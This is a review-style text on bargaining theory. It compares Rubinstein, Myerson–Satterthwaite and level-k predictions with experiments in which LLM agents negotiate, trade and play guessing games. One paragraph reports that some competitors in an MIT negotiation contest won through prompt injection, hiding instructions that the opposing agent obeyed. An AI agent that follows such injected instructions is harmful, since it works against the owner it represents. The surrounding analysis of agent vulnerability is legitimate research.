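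### Alternating offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved a game in which two players take turns proposing a split until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both players value a share less the later they get it, which economists measure with a discount factor, δ. A player whose δ is 0.9 values $10 in the next round as much as $9 now, so a higher δ means more patience.

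Let *x* be the share that the first player keeps when proposing, and *y* the share that the second player keeps when proposing. With no last round, the game looks the same every time a player's turn comes, so these shares never change. If the second player refuses an offer, they can get *y* one round later, which is worth δ₂*y* now. The first player has to offer exactly that much:

1 − *x* = δ₂*y*

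By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Putting the two together gives the first player's share:

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both players have a δ of 0.9, the first gets 0.1/0.19, or 52.6 per cent. If the second player's δ is only 0.8, the first gets 0.2/0.28, or 71.4 per cent. If the less patient player opens instead, that player gets 35.7 per cent, so patience matters much more than moving first. If the next round is worth nothing to the second player, the first player gets everything, as in the ultimatum game.

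Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. It implies that the more patient side gets more, that making the first offer helps a little, and that each side's percentage doesn't depend on the size of the sum. The first offer should also be accepted, since both players can foresee how further bargaining would end.

When the players are equally patient, the equilibrium is so close to an equal split that we can't distinguish it from the result of a taste for fairness, so a good test needs players whose patience differs. The equilibrium also depends on there being no last round. If the rules allow only ten offers and both players have a δ of 0.9, the second player makes the tenth offer, which is an ultimatum, and could demand everything. Working backward from that offer gives the opener 34.3 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent when the number of offers is unlimited.

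### Private values

In Rubinstein's model, the players know how much there is to divide, but a seller seldom knows the most a buyer would pay. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this kind of ignorance can make full efficiency impossible.

Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value for an item could each be anything from $0 to $100, and each knows only their own figure. A seller whose cost is $40 has a reason to claim it is $60, and a buyer who values the item at $70 has a reason to claim $50. If both misstate their figures this way, they fail to make a trade that would have gained them $30 in total.

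Under Vickrey's idea, a central program could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither could gain by lying. But if the cost is $40 and the value is $70, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $70, and somebody else has to supply the missing $30. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that if a trade might or might not be worthwhile, and both sides are free to walk away, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. When every cost and value between $0 and $100 is equally likely, the best possible procedure makes a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. It achieves 84 per cent of the possible gains and loses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades.

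Perfectly rational agents will therefore sometimes fail to agree when they should, so a failed negotiation is not in itself a sign of irrationality. But the theorem doesn't apply when there is certain to be a deal that benefits both sides, and most experiments with language models use such cases.

### Patience as an instruction

Rubinstein's players dislike waiting because they want their money sooner. A language model gets no money, and the next round arrives within seconds. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, therefore separate the owner's real cost of delay from the discount factor written into the agent's prompt. The two are the same for a person, but an agent's owner can write any discount factor into the prompt.

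In Rubinstein's model, a bargainer who seems more patient gets a larger share, so an owner should never tell an agent that it is less patient than the owner really is. Liang and Xu tested discount factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for one side's agent, kept the other side's at 0.9, and told each agent the other's figure. When the owner's true figure was 0.7, seven of nine models earned most as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt, as the theory suggests. But when the true figure was 0.9, five of the nine earned more as buyers with a lower figure in the prompt. Agents with lower discount factors settled sooner, which may explain this. Some of the gain is probably luck, because Liang and Xu picked the best of the three settings after seeing the results.

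Without discount factors in the prompts, negotiations averaged 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, with no clear change in how much value the deals created. So the AI models settled even without a penalty for delay, which is the only thing that makes players settle in Rubinstein's model.

### Dividing the gains in a supply chain

Liang and Xu's main experiment is the most direct test of whether patience determines who gains. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). They negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds. The prompts give both agents the two discount factors and the formulas for their profits, but not the equilibrium strategy.

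When demand is hidden, the benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection by requiring players to draw sensible conclusions about hidden facts from each other's moves. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated against copies of themselves, 2,160 times in all. The strongest model from each company then negotiated against the other two.

| Buyer's δ / seller's δ | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Copies of one model | Different companies' models |
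|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.9 / 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |

The theory correctly predicted that the more patient side would get more, but it overstated the effect of patience. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, changing which side was patient moved the buyer's share by 31 percentage points, compared with 78 in equilibrium. All nine models came closer to an equal split than the equilibrium does.

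Liang and Xu call patience the strongest driver of the division because it accounts for 90 per cent of the variation that their analysis explains. But the analysis explains only about 15 per cent of the variation in buyers' shares, so patience accounts for about 14 per cent of the total. The analysis also compared patience with only three other factors, which did not include the company that made the model.

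Buyers got 54.1 per cent when they made the first offer and 52.8 per cent when they didn't, so going first made hardly any difference. Rubinstein's formula, which ignores the hidden demand, would give the first mover an average advantage of about eight points across the four pairs of discount factors in the experiment. But the agents knew about the ten-round limit, and when both players are patient, that limit turns the advantage into a disadvantage. Backward induction from the tenth round gives the first mover a slight disadvantage on average over the same four pairs, so the result is weak evidence against the theory.

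Hidden demand affected behaviour roughly as the equilibrium predicts. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, since a seller who believes this will ask for less. Liang and Xu coded the agents' reasoning and found that high-demand buyers pretended at an average rate of 13.8 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for low-demand buyers, who have nothing to gain from it. Low-demand buyers more often tried to prove that their demand was low. But buyers pretended least when they were impatient, which is when they would pretend most in equilibrium. Sellers who opened also departed from the equilibrium, in which they would make an offer designed to reveal the buyer's type. They proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand.

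### Delay and unprofitable deals

Agents in the main experiment reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible gains. They took 2.98 rounds on average, whereas rational players would have taken 1.25. With the discount factors in the prompts applied, this delay reduces the value they achieved to 66 per cent, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium. The loss comes mainly from those assigned discount factors, and a real delay might matter much less. A firm whose agents exchange offers in seconds would hardly notice a third round, though a firm that had a manager approve every offer might.

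Some models also accepted deals that lost money, against the prompt's instructions. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine that were not reasoning models, did this in 36 and 20 per cent of negotiations respectively. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did it in 3 per cent, and the strongest model from each company never did. More capable models clearly come closer to perfect rationality in this minimal sense. Both non-reasoning models were also old, so either their age or their lack of reasoning could explain their higher rates.

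### Which model gets more

The strongest models divided the gains differently from one another, although they would be expected to divide them similarly if capability brought models to the equilibrium. For each model, the table shows the buyer's share when copies of it played each other, and then the model's own share against the other two.

| Model | Buyer's share, copies | Own share as buyer, against others | Own share as seller, against others |
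|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max looks like a superb buyer when it plays against itself, mostly because it is a poor seller. Gemini 3 Pro did best in both roles. As a buyer, it was the furthest of the three models from the equilibrium because it took more than the equilibrium share. It typically opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the gains, and its opponents conceded more than they should have.

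Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one had an advantage. GPT-5-mini got 35 per cent when buying from GPT-5.2, but when they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52 per cent as the buyer. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations without detectably changing the split.

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found similarly large differences among six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one game, a seller valued an item at 40 and a buyer valued it at 60, and neither knew the other's figure. Each model played 120 games in each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer, GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to beat its opponents in both. In an ultimatum game with several turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35, apparently out of 100, when it proposed to GPT-4.1 mini.

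Ríos and colleagues gave the buyer and seller no stated cost of delay, so Rubinstein's formula doesn't pick out a price, and rational players could agree on anything between 40 and 60. Game theory therefore doesn't predict that the models would converge on one equilibrium, as Ríos and colleagues say it does. They also say the models settled into separate strategic equilibria, but the experiment didn't check that the models' habits were equilibria, and GPT-4.1 mini, at least, could probably have earned more by bargaining differently. The results support the more modest point that a theory with many possible prices doesn't determine which one a given pair of models will reach.

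### Opening offers

Ríos and colleagues also report that their models are prone to anchoring, in which the first number someone mentions pulls later numbers towards it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against a copy of itself, with sellers' values between 20 and 40 and buyers' values between 60 and 80. The seller's opening price correlated strongly with the final price, at 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

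This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it seems. Before comparing prices, the researchers converted each one into a position between the seller's value (0) and the buyer's (1). Suppose a model always opens at 50 and settles at 48, whatever the values are. These prices become 0.75 and 0.70 in a game with values of 20 and 60, but 0.25 and 0.20 in a game with values of 40 and 80. The converted opening and final prices rise and fall together even though the opening price has no influence on the final one. This concern applies here because many of the sellers opened at 50 regardless of their costs. An experimenter could settle the question by choosing the opening price at random.

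Always opening at the same round number departs from careful calculation, but it was fairly harmless in this experiment because a price of 50 left both sides with a profit in every game.

A further test widened the gap between the two values from 10 to 90. Sellers got the larger share when the gap was small, and buyers did when it was large. In Rubinstein's model, each player's percentage doesn't depend on the sum being divided, but the players know that sum. A seller who doesn't know that the buyer would pay far more has no reason to raise the price in proportion, so this pattern may reflect the sellers' lack of information more than irrationality.

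### Bargaining power described in words

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people negotiating the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The human data came from an earlier experiment, and four small OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times against copies of themselves.

People typically settled at $230,000, exactly halfway. The median price was $225,000 for two of the models, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano, so all four medians favoured the buyer. The human result is close to Rubinstein's equilibrium for two patient players, but fairness explains an equal split just as easily.

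Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers to show how people and models concede:

offer in round *n* = *d* + *b* tanh(*an* − *c*)

This curve is flat, then steep, then flat again. The number *d* is the middle of the range of offers, *b* is half the width of that range, *a* is how fast the offers move through it, and *c* sets when they move. People mostly held firm, conceded in a short burst, and then held firm again. Buyers run by GPT-4.1-mini moved slowly and steadily.

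For all four models, the buyers' offers centred on $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept. Shah and colleagues see this as a failure to work out how much room there was to bargain. But the buyer prompts they print, from a later part of the experiment, give $225,000 as the buyer's target price. If the first part used the same wording, the models were following instructions and did very well for the buyer.

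That later part is more informative. Shah and colleagues changed the story so that one side was strong, with good alternatives and no hurry, or weak, with few alternatives and a pressing need to close. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer a lower price. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby:

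| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini moved in the right direction, and only for buyers. Two models didn't respond at all, and o4-mini got a much better price for a desperate seller than for one who could wait.

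This seems to contradict Liang and Xu, whose agents responded to patience. Their prompts stated patience as a number and gave the formula that used it, whereas a house buyer with an impatient family has to infer that haste is a weakness. Their models were also mostly newer and stronger. Running the house stories on current models would show which difference matters. Real owners are more likely to describe their circumstances than to state a discount factor, so the result affects how well even the theory's directional predictions would hold in practice.

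### Trades that benefit both sides

Negotiators often have several things to settle, which can let them increase the total value as well as divide it. In an experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two agents had to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent scored two points for each unit of A and one for each unit of B, and the other had the opposite preferences. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they score 400 points together. If they split both goods equally, they score 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

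The agents ran on two small Llama models, with 30 trials for each version of the task. With only an instruction to negotiate, they reached deals worth 75 and 76 per cent of the maximum, hardly better than splitting everything in half. A fixed format for offers raised this to 83.5 per cent for one model and made almost no difference for the other. Selfish agents have good reason to look for the better trade, since giving up one point to get two back leaves them better off. They were instructed to keep their values private, which made the trade harder to find, but an agent could have asked for more of one good and offered more of the other without revealing any figures.

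The same two models also took part in a Vickrey auction, where optimal play requires much less of them in theory. The bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. One model's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. The other model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and equaled 90 only once, but the bidder with the highest value still won every time. If the runner-up bid its true value of 65, any bid above 65 would have won at the same price, so these errors cost the winner nothing. This supports Varian's case for such auctions, but only modestly, because the test covered two models and one set of values.

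### What talk adds

To test whether talk matters, Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment with numerical offers only. The agreement rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, and the differences between companies' models remained. Average shares hardly changed, but some models' results moved in opposite directions. The buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 per cent for GPT-5-mini, while the division shifted towards the seller for two of Google's models.

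The largest body of evidence on language comes from a competition run by researchers at MIT. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for negotiating agents, then played every agent against every other in about 120,000 negotiations. According to Liang and Xu, a later version covers 182,812 negotiations. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. They negotiated the price of a chair, as well as a tenancy and a job offer, where both sides could gain by conceding on one issue in return for another.

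GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth, meaning how much the instructions emphasised friendliness and empathy. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often but got worse terms when they did. In the negotiations over several issues, they still earned more overall because the extra agreements more than made up for the worse terms. Agents with dominant instructions got better terms when they reached a deal.

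The theory of private values predicts the trade-off between closing deals and getting good terms. A seller who holds out for a better price will sometimes lose a buyer who would have paid a slightly lower one. Warmth itself plays no part in the theory. But people chose their own instructions, and someone who asks an agent to be kind may also ask it to concede, so we can't tell from the correlation whether tone or willingness to concede produced the extra deals.

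Some competitors succeeded with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that the other agent obeys them. Players in Rubinstein's model and in Myerson and Satterthwaite's can lie about their values and make misleading offers, but they can't rewrite one another's strategies. An agent vulnerable to prompt injection can lose a negotiation even if it calculates perfectly and wants only its own payoff.

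### Simulated markets

In a market with many sellers, a buyer can use one seller's offer to bargain with another, and competition should favour whoever offers the best deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this happens in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents for invented customers search for invented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, ask the businesses' agents questions, receive proposals and pay.

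The best models came close to the greatest possible total benefit, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

In Rubinstein's model, the player who makes the first offer also has a small advantage. It comes from the fact that waiting for the next offer makes a deal worth less. A customer's agent that already has proposals from several businesses doesn't have to wait, so a rational agent would read them all unless that took a great deal of effort. If real shopping agents favored the first proposal instead, businesses would profit more from replying faster than from cutting prices or improving the food, and standard models of competition would predict the wrong winners.

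### Agents trading for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company's models traded its employees' belongings. Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later handed over the goods.

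Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel but carried out the trades from only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other runs, each volunteer had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The comparison between the models is therefore based mainly on deals that were never carried out, though they involved real possessions and the volunteers' own price limits.

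For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. If both models had played the same equilibrium, they should have got the same prices. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people represented once by each model, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. If people don't notice that their agent bargains poorly, competition is unlikely to eliminate such agents.

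Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Anthropic's result fits the theoretical view that price limits matter and tone doesn't, but it fits less well with the MIT competition, where instructions made a large difference. Competitors there spent days refining complete strategies, whereas Anthropic's volunteers mostly expressed a preference about style in a short interview. Anthropic's market was also small and friendly, and some of the volunteers didn't want their colleagues to think of them as hagglers.

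Firms already use negotiating agents. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts in 2022, and Liang and Xu put the number of suppliers in the thousands. Such systems give an agent permitted ranges and fallback rules, so it has less freedom than the agents in these experiments had. To compare the agent's deals with an equilibrium, a researcher would need to know the most Walmart would have paid and the least each supplier would have accepted, and both sides have good reason to keep those figures secret.

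## What agents and people assume about each other's rationality

The equilibrium prediction assumes that every player's rationality is common knowledge. Bargaining experiments rarely test this assumption separately, because a generous offer may reflect either kindness or doubt about the other player's rationality. Researchers therefore often use a guessing game, in which choosing a high or low number is neither generous nor mean.

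### The guessing game

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. Players who tie share the prize.

When players guess numbers from 0 to 100 and aim for two-thirds of the average, the target can't exceed 67, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If everyone knows this, the average can't exceed 67, and the target can't exceed 44. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 30, then 20, and eventually to zero, the equilibrium. Each step requires another layer of knowledge about the other players' rationality. With whole numbers, it takes 11 steps to reach zero, as Barak and Costa-Gomes note in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025).

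Most people stop much earlier. A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. One who expects everyone else to guess 33 guesses 22, and the next step gives 15. Economists call this a level-k model, where k is the number of steps a player takes. Someone who could reason all the way to zero should still guess about 22 if they expect everyone else to guess 33, so a guess of 22 doesn't show that the player is incapable of a third step.

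With only two players, beliefs no longer matter, because two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. If the guesses are 30 and 60, the target is 30. Zero therefore never loses. A player who wants to win but chooses another number probably hasn't worked this out. Comparing the two versions helps separate a player's skill from what they assume about others.

### What people expect of machines

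Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play the three-person game for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38 per cent guessed higher, by about 7. The number choosing zero rose from three students (4.2 per cent) to eleven (15.3 per cent).

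The strongest reasoners contributed disproportionately to this shift. About a third of the students who could solve the two-player game and passed two further checks chose zero against the models, compared with a tenth of the rest. But this group was small, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for its size. Of the eleven students who chose zero, six said the models could reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize, so people can expect equilibrium play from a machine without thinking of it as selfish.

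The students always played against people first, so some may have guessed lower against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. In the three sessions where students had already played other versions of the game before playing this one against people, the gap in average guesses shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The instructions also called the models "advanced", which may have encouraged students to expect clever play.

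GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50. The students who expected them to choose zero were wrong, but the mistake didn't make them lose, because any number below 50 wins against two guesses of 50. Even a guess of zero wins, since it makes the target 22, which is closer to zero than to 50.

However, *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) found that people hardly changed their strategies against language models in tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. Perhaps the players didn't expect the models to play differently from people, or couldn't see how to exploit the difference in such a complicated game.

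A third experiment varied what people were told about their opponent independently of who or what the opponent actually was. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people each bid against another person or a small neural network for a prize of 100 points. Both players paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize. This rule can push bids above the value of the prize. A player who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 points by giving up, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning.

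When the description said that the opponent was or might be human, the typical price rose by 6.7 points, whether or not the opponent really was human. When it mentioned an AI "trained to play optimally", the price fell by 8.8 points. Calling the opponent just "an AI" had no detectable effect, so participants don't seem to have equated AI with rationality. Each description was used in separate sessions, so the groups may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear how much the descriptions affected prices by changing what people believed, because by the end, 61 per cent of those truthfully told that their opponent was human guessed that it was an AI.

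### What language models expect of people

Early language models overestimated human rationality even where no strategy was involved. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the higher average payout, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so the models may have learned this mistake from human writing.

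In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues reran 16 versions of the guessing game from five earlier papers, with five models in place of human players. They described the human opponents in the prompt and asked for each guess 50 times. In most comparisons with known human averages, the models guessed lower than people had.

A low guess can be the best choice. In one of the original experiments, students guessed 36.7 on average when the target was two thirds of the average guess. A player who joins 17 such students does best to guess 24. When the target was half of the average guess, the students guessed 27.1 on average, and the best guess for someone joining them is 13.

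| Player | Average guess, target two thirds | Average guess, target half |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| Best guess against them | 24 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Llama's average guesses were closest to the equilibrium and furthest from the winning number in the two-thirds game. A guess of 3 in that game would miss the target by about 20, and at least one of 17 students would almost certainly be closer. The two GPT models came within about two points of the best guess there but guessed too high when the target was half the average.

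These results don't cleanly measure what the models believed about people. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so a low guess could come from imitating a student poorly. The prompt didn't mention a prize either.

The models showed a lack of skill in the two-player game. Zero is the best choice whatever the opponent does, but none of their explanations included this fact. Their average choices ranged from 19 to 26 against first-year students, and from 1 to 20 against the audience of an academic conference on decision-making. Adjusting to the opponent in this way is pointless when zero is always best.

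Newer models play differently against people and machines. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025, not the Kim who ran the voting experiments) asked 28 models to maximise their chances of winning the two-thirds game, telling them that their opponents were humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Among the 21 models that guessed lower against AIs, the median guess was 20 against humans and zero against AIs. Kim takes this as a sign of self-awareness, but a model could make the same guesses by relying on a stereotype that machines are logical.

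A guess of 20 is quite good against the students in the table. Zero is the right guess against GPT-5, whose median guess against AIs was zero, but it can lose against other models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought it was playing models like itself, its median guess was 7.5. If everyone in a large group guessed 7.5, the target would be 5, and a newcomer who guessed zero would lose. Agents that assume all AIs are rational can therefore misjudge other AIs, much as earlier models misjudged people.

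An agent that expects people to behave as it does will make different mistakes in different games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons, describes language models as fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. A fair-minded proposer that expected responders to be equally fair would offer more than it needed to.

### Reading an opponent in a division game

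Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, separately tested how well LLMs calculate and how well they read opponents. In one of their four games, two players divide a sum by each demanding between 1 and 20 points. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get their demands. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand earns 80 per cent of it and the other earns nothing. The best demand against an opponent who demands 20 is 19, which earns 15.2 points. An opponent who has worked that out demands 19, so the best demand against them is 18, and so on down.

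When the prompt described how many steps the opponent would reason, four recent models gave exactly the right demand in 49 to 88 per cent of trials, and were within one step in 89 to 94 per cent. Across the four games, they nearly always calculated each step correctly, and their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps. When the models had to infer how many steps the opponent would reason from 30 earlier moves, accuracy in the division game fell below 3 per cent.

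The scoring may explain much of that collapse. The simulated opponents made random errors, but less often when an error would lose them more points. Under the paper's formula, even at its most precise setting, an opponent whose best demand is 15 demands 15 only about half of the time, and usually demands 14, 13 or 12 otherwise. The scoring counts 14 as the correct reply, but 14 earns only about 5.5 points on average against this opponent, because it usually earns nothing when the opponent demands 14 or less. A demand of 12 earns about 8.4. A model that responded sensibly to the record would therefore get no credit, even if it had understood the opponent perfectly.

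Agents that misjudge each other could in principle correct themselves over repeated play. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that language models largely fail to do this. In his public goods game, people's contributions declined over time, while the models' stayed flat or rose. But some reasoning models do respond to how a partner plays. They cooperated with generous partners and mostly defected against extortionate ones.

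### The best offer to an unknown responder

In the ultimatum game, a proposer's assumptions about the responder can matter more than its skill at calculating. An offer of 1 per cent is right if the responder maximises its payoff, but earns nothing if the responder refuses anything below 25 per cent. GPT-5 mini seems to have mistakenly treated responders as payoff maximisers when it advised people to offer other people about 4 per cent.

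Suppose the proposer knows that responders are a mixture of these two types but can't tell which one it faces. An offer of 1 per cent keeps 99 per cent of the sum if the responder is a maximiser and nothing otherwise. An offer of 25 per cent keeps 75 per cent for certain. Offers between the two only give more to maximisers, and higher offers win no extra acceptances. If *q* is the share of maximisers, the low offer is better when:

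99*q* > 75

This means that *q* must be above about 76 per cent. The table gives the proposer's average earnings as a percentage of the sum.

| Maximisers | Offering 1% | Offering 25% | Best offer | If the proposer can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5 | 75 | 25% | 87.0 |
| 60% | 59.4 | 75 | 25% | 89.4 |
| 80% | 79.2 | 75 | 1% | 94.2 |
| 90% | 89.1 | 75 | 1% | 96.6 |

If 60 per cent of responders are maximisers, who would accept 1 per cent of the sum, and the rest reject anything below a quarter, a perfectly rational proposer offers a quarter. Offering that much to a maximiser gives up 24 points unnecessarily, but offering 1 per cent to one of the others loses 75. The proposer should therefore make the equilibrium offer of 1 per cent only if very confident that the responder is a maximiser.

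The threshold is lower with more realistic human responders, because some people accept very low offers. At the acceptance rates Yudkowsky cites for dividing $10, a proposer limited to whole dollars should offer $5 if fewer than about 6 per cent of responders are maximisers, $4 if the share is between 6 and about 50 per cent, and $1 if it is higher. An offer of $3 or $2 is never best. If AI agents that maximise their payoffs gradually replaced people as responders, offers could stay near the human level for a long time and then suddenly drop.

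The owner of a maximiser has good reason to conceal the agent's goal. In the simpler example, a responder that passes for a stubborn human gets 25 per cent instead of 1. Ferraz and Houf point out that the European Union's AI Act requires people to be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but leaves open what else they should be told. An owner could therefore comply by using only the label "an AI", which had no detectable effect in Ferraz and Houf's auction, and still not tell a proposer the fact that would matter most, that the agent is a maximiser.

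## Whether other models predict AI agents better

Behavioural economists have built several theories of how people actually play games, and three of them make definite predictions for the ultimatum game. A forecaster has reason to replace perfect rationality only if one of these theories, or some simpler rule, predicts AI agents better.

### Inequality aversion

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that players care about money but dislike unequal outcomes. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies their formula to language models. A player who gets *x* while the other gets *y* values the outcome at:

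*x* − α(*y* − *x*) if the player has less than the other

*x* − β(*x* − *y*) if the player has more

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead. Suppose the sum is 1 and a responder is offered a share *x* below half. Accepting is worth *x* − α(1 − 2*x*) and refusing is worth zero, so the responder accepts when:

*x* ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

A selfish responder has an α of zero and accepts any offer. At α = 1, the cutoff is one third. The cutoff approaches half as α grows but never reaches it. Typical estimates for people put α between 0.6 and 1, which gives cutoffs between 27 and 33 per cent.

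Solving the formula for α gives α = *m*/(1 − 2*m*), where *m* is the responder's minimum acceptable share. We can therefore calculate α for each of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested.

| Model | Average minimum acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 16.5% | 0.25 |
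| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 7.1 |

None of these falls in the human range, and they aren't stable traits of the models. When the larger Llama played another AI on its own behalf, its minimum rose from about 2 per cent of $10 to about 53 per cent of $10,000, according to the most detailed regression in Araujo and Uhlig. The lower figure implies an α of about 0.03, but no α can produce the higher one.

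A proposer who is ahead and gives up a dollar narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2β to the proposer. A proposer whose β is below a half therefore offers only the least the responder will accept, and one whose β is above a half offers an equal split. Neither would offer more than half to a responder who is sure to accept half, because the proposer would be giving up money to end up with less than the responder. Yet Mistral and the smaller Llama offered 62 and 68 per cent on average. Inequality aversion can't explain those offers, whatever the values of α and β.

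### Errors that depend on their cost

Quantal response theory assumes that players make mistakes, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of a move is proportional to *e* raised to the power λ*U*, where *U* is the move's expected payoff and λ measures the player's precision. For a responder who gets *x* dollars by accepting and nothing by refusing, this gives a logistic curve:

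P(accept) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−λ*x*))

If λ is zero, the responder accepts any offer half of the time. As λ grows, the probability of accepting a positive offer approaches 1. A responder who cares only about money therefore accepts every positive offer at least half of the time, whatever the value of λ, but people accept some positive offers less often than that. To fit human behavior, we have to replace *x* with the value that an inequality-averse player puts on the split. The table compares both versions, with λ at 0.5 and α at 0.8, to the human acceptance rates that Yudkowsky cites for offers out of $10.

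| Offer | Money only | With inequality aversion | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 62% | 6% | 20% |
| $2 | 73% | 20% | 27% |
| $3 | 82% | 48% | 45% |
| $4 | 88% | 77% | 79% |
| $5 | 92% | 92% | 96% |

Language models have produced curves of this shape for some time. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the largest model tested rarely accepted offers of up to 10 per cent and almost always accepted offers of half or more, which closely matches how people respond. Smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate.

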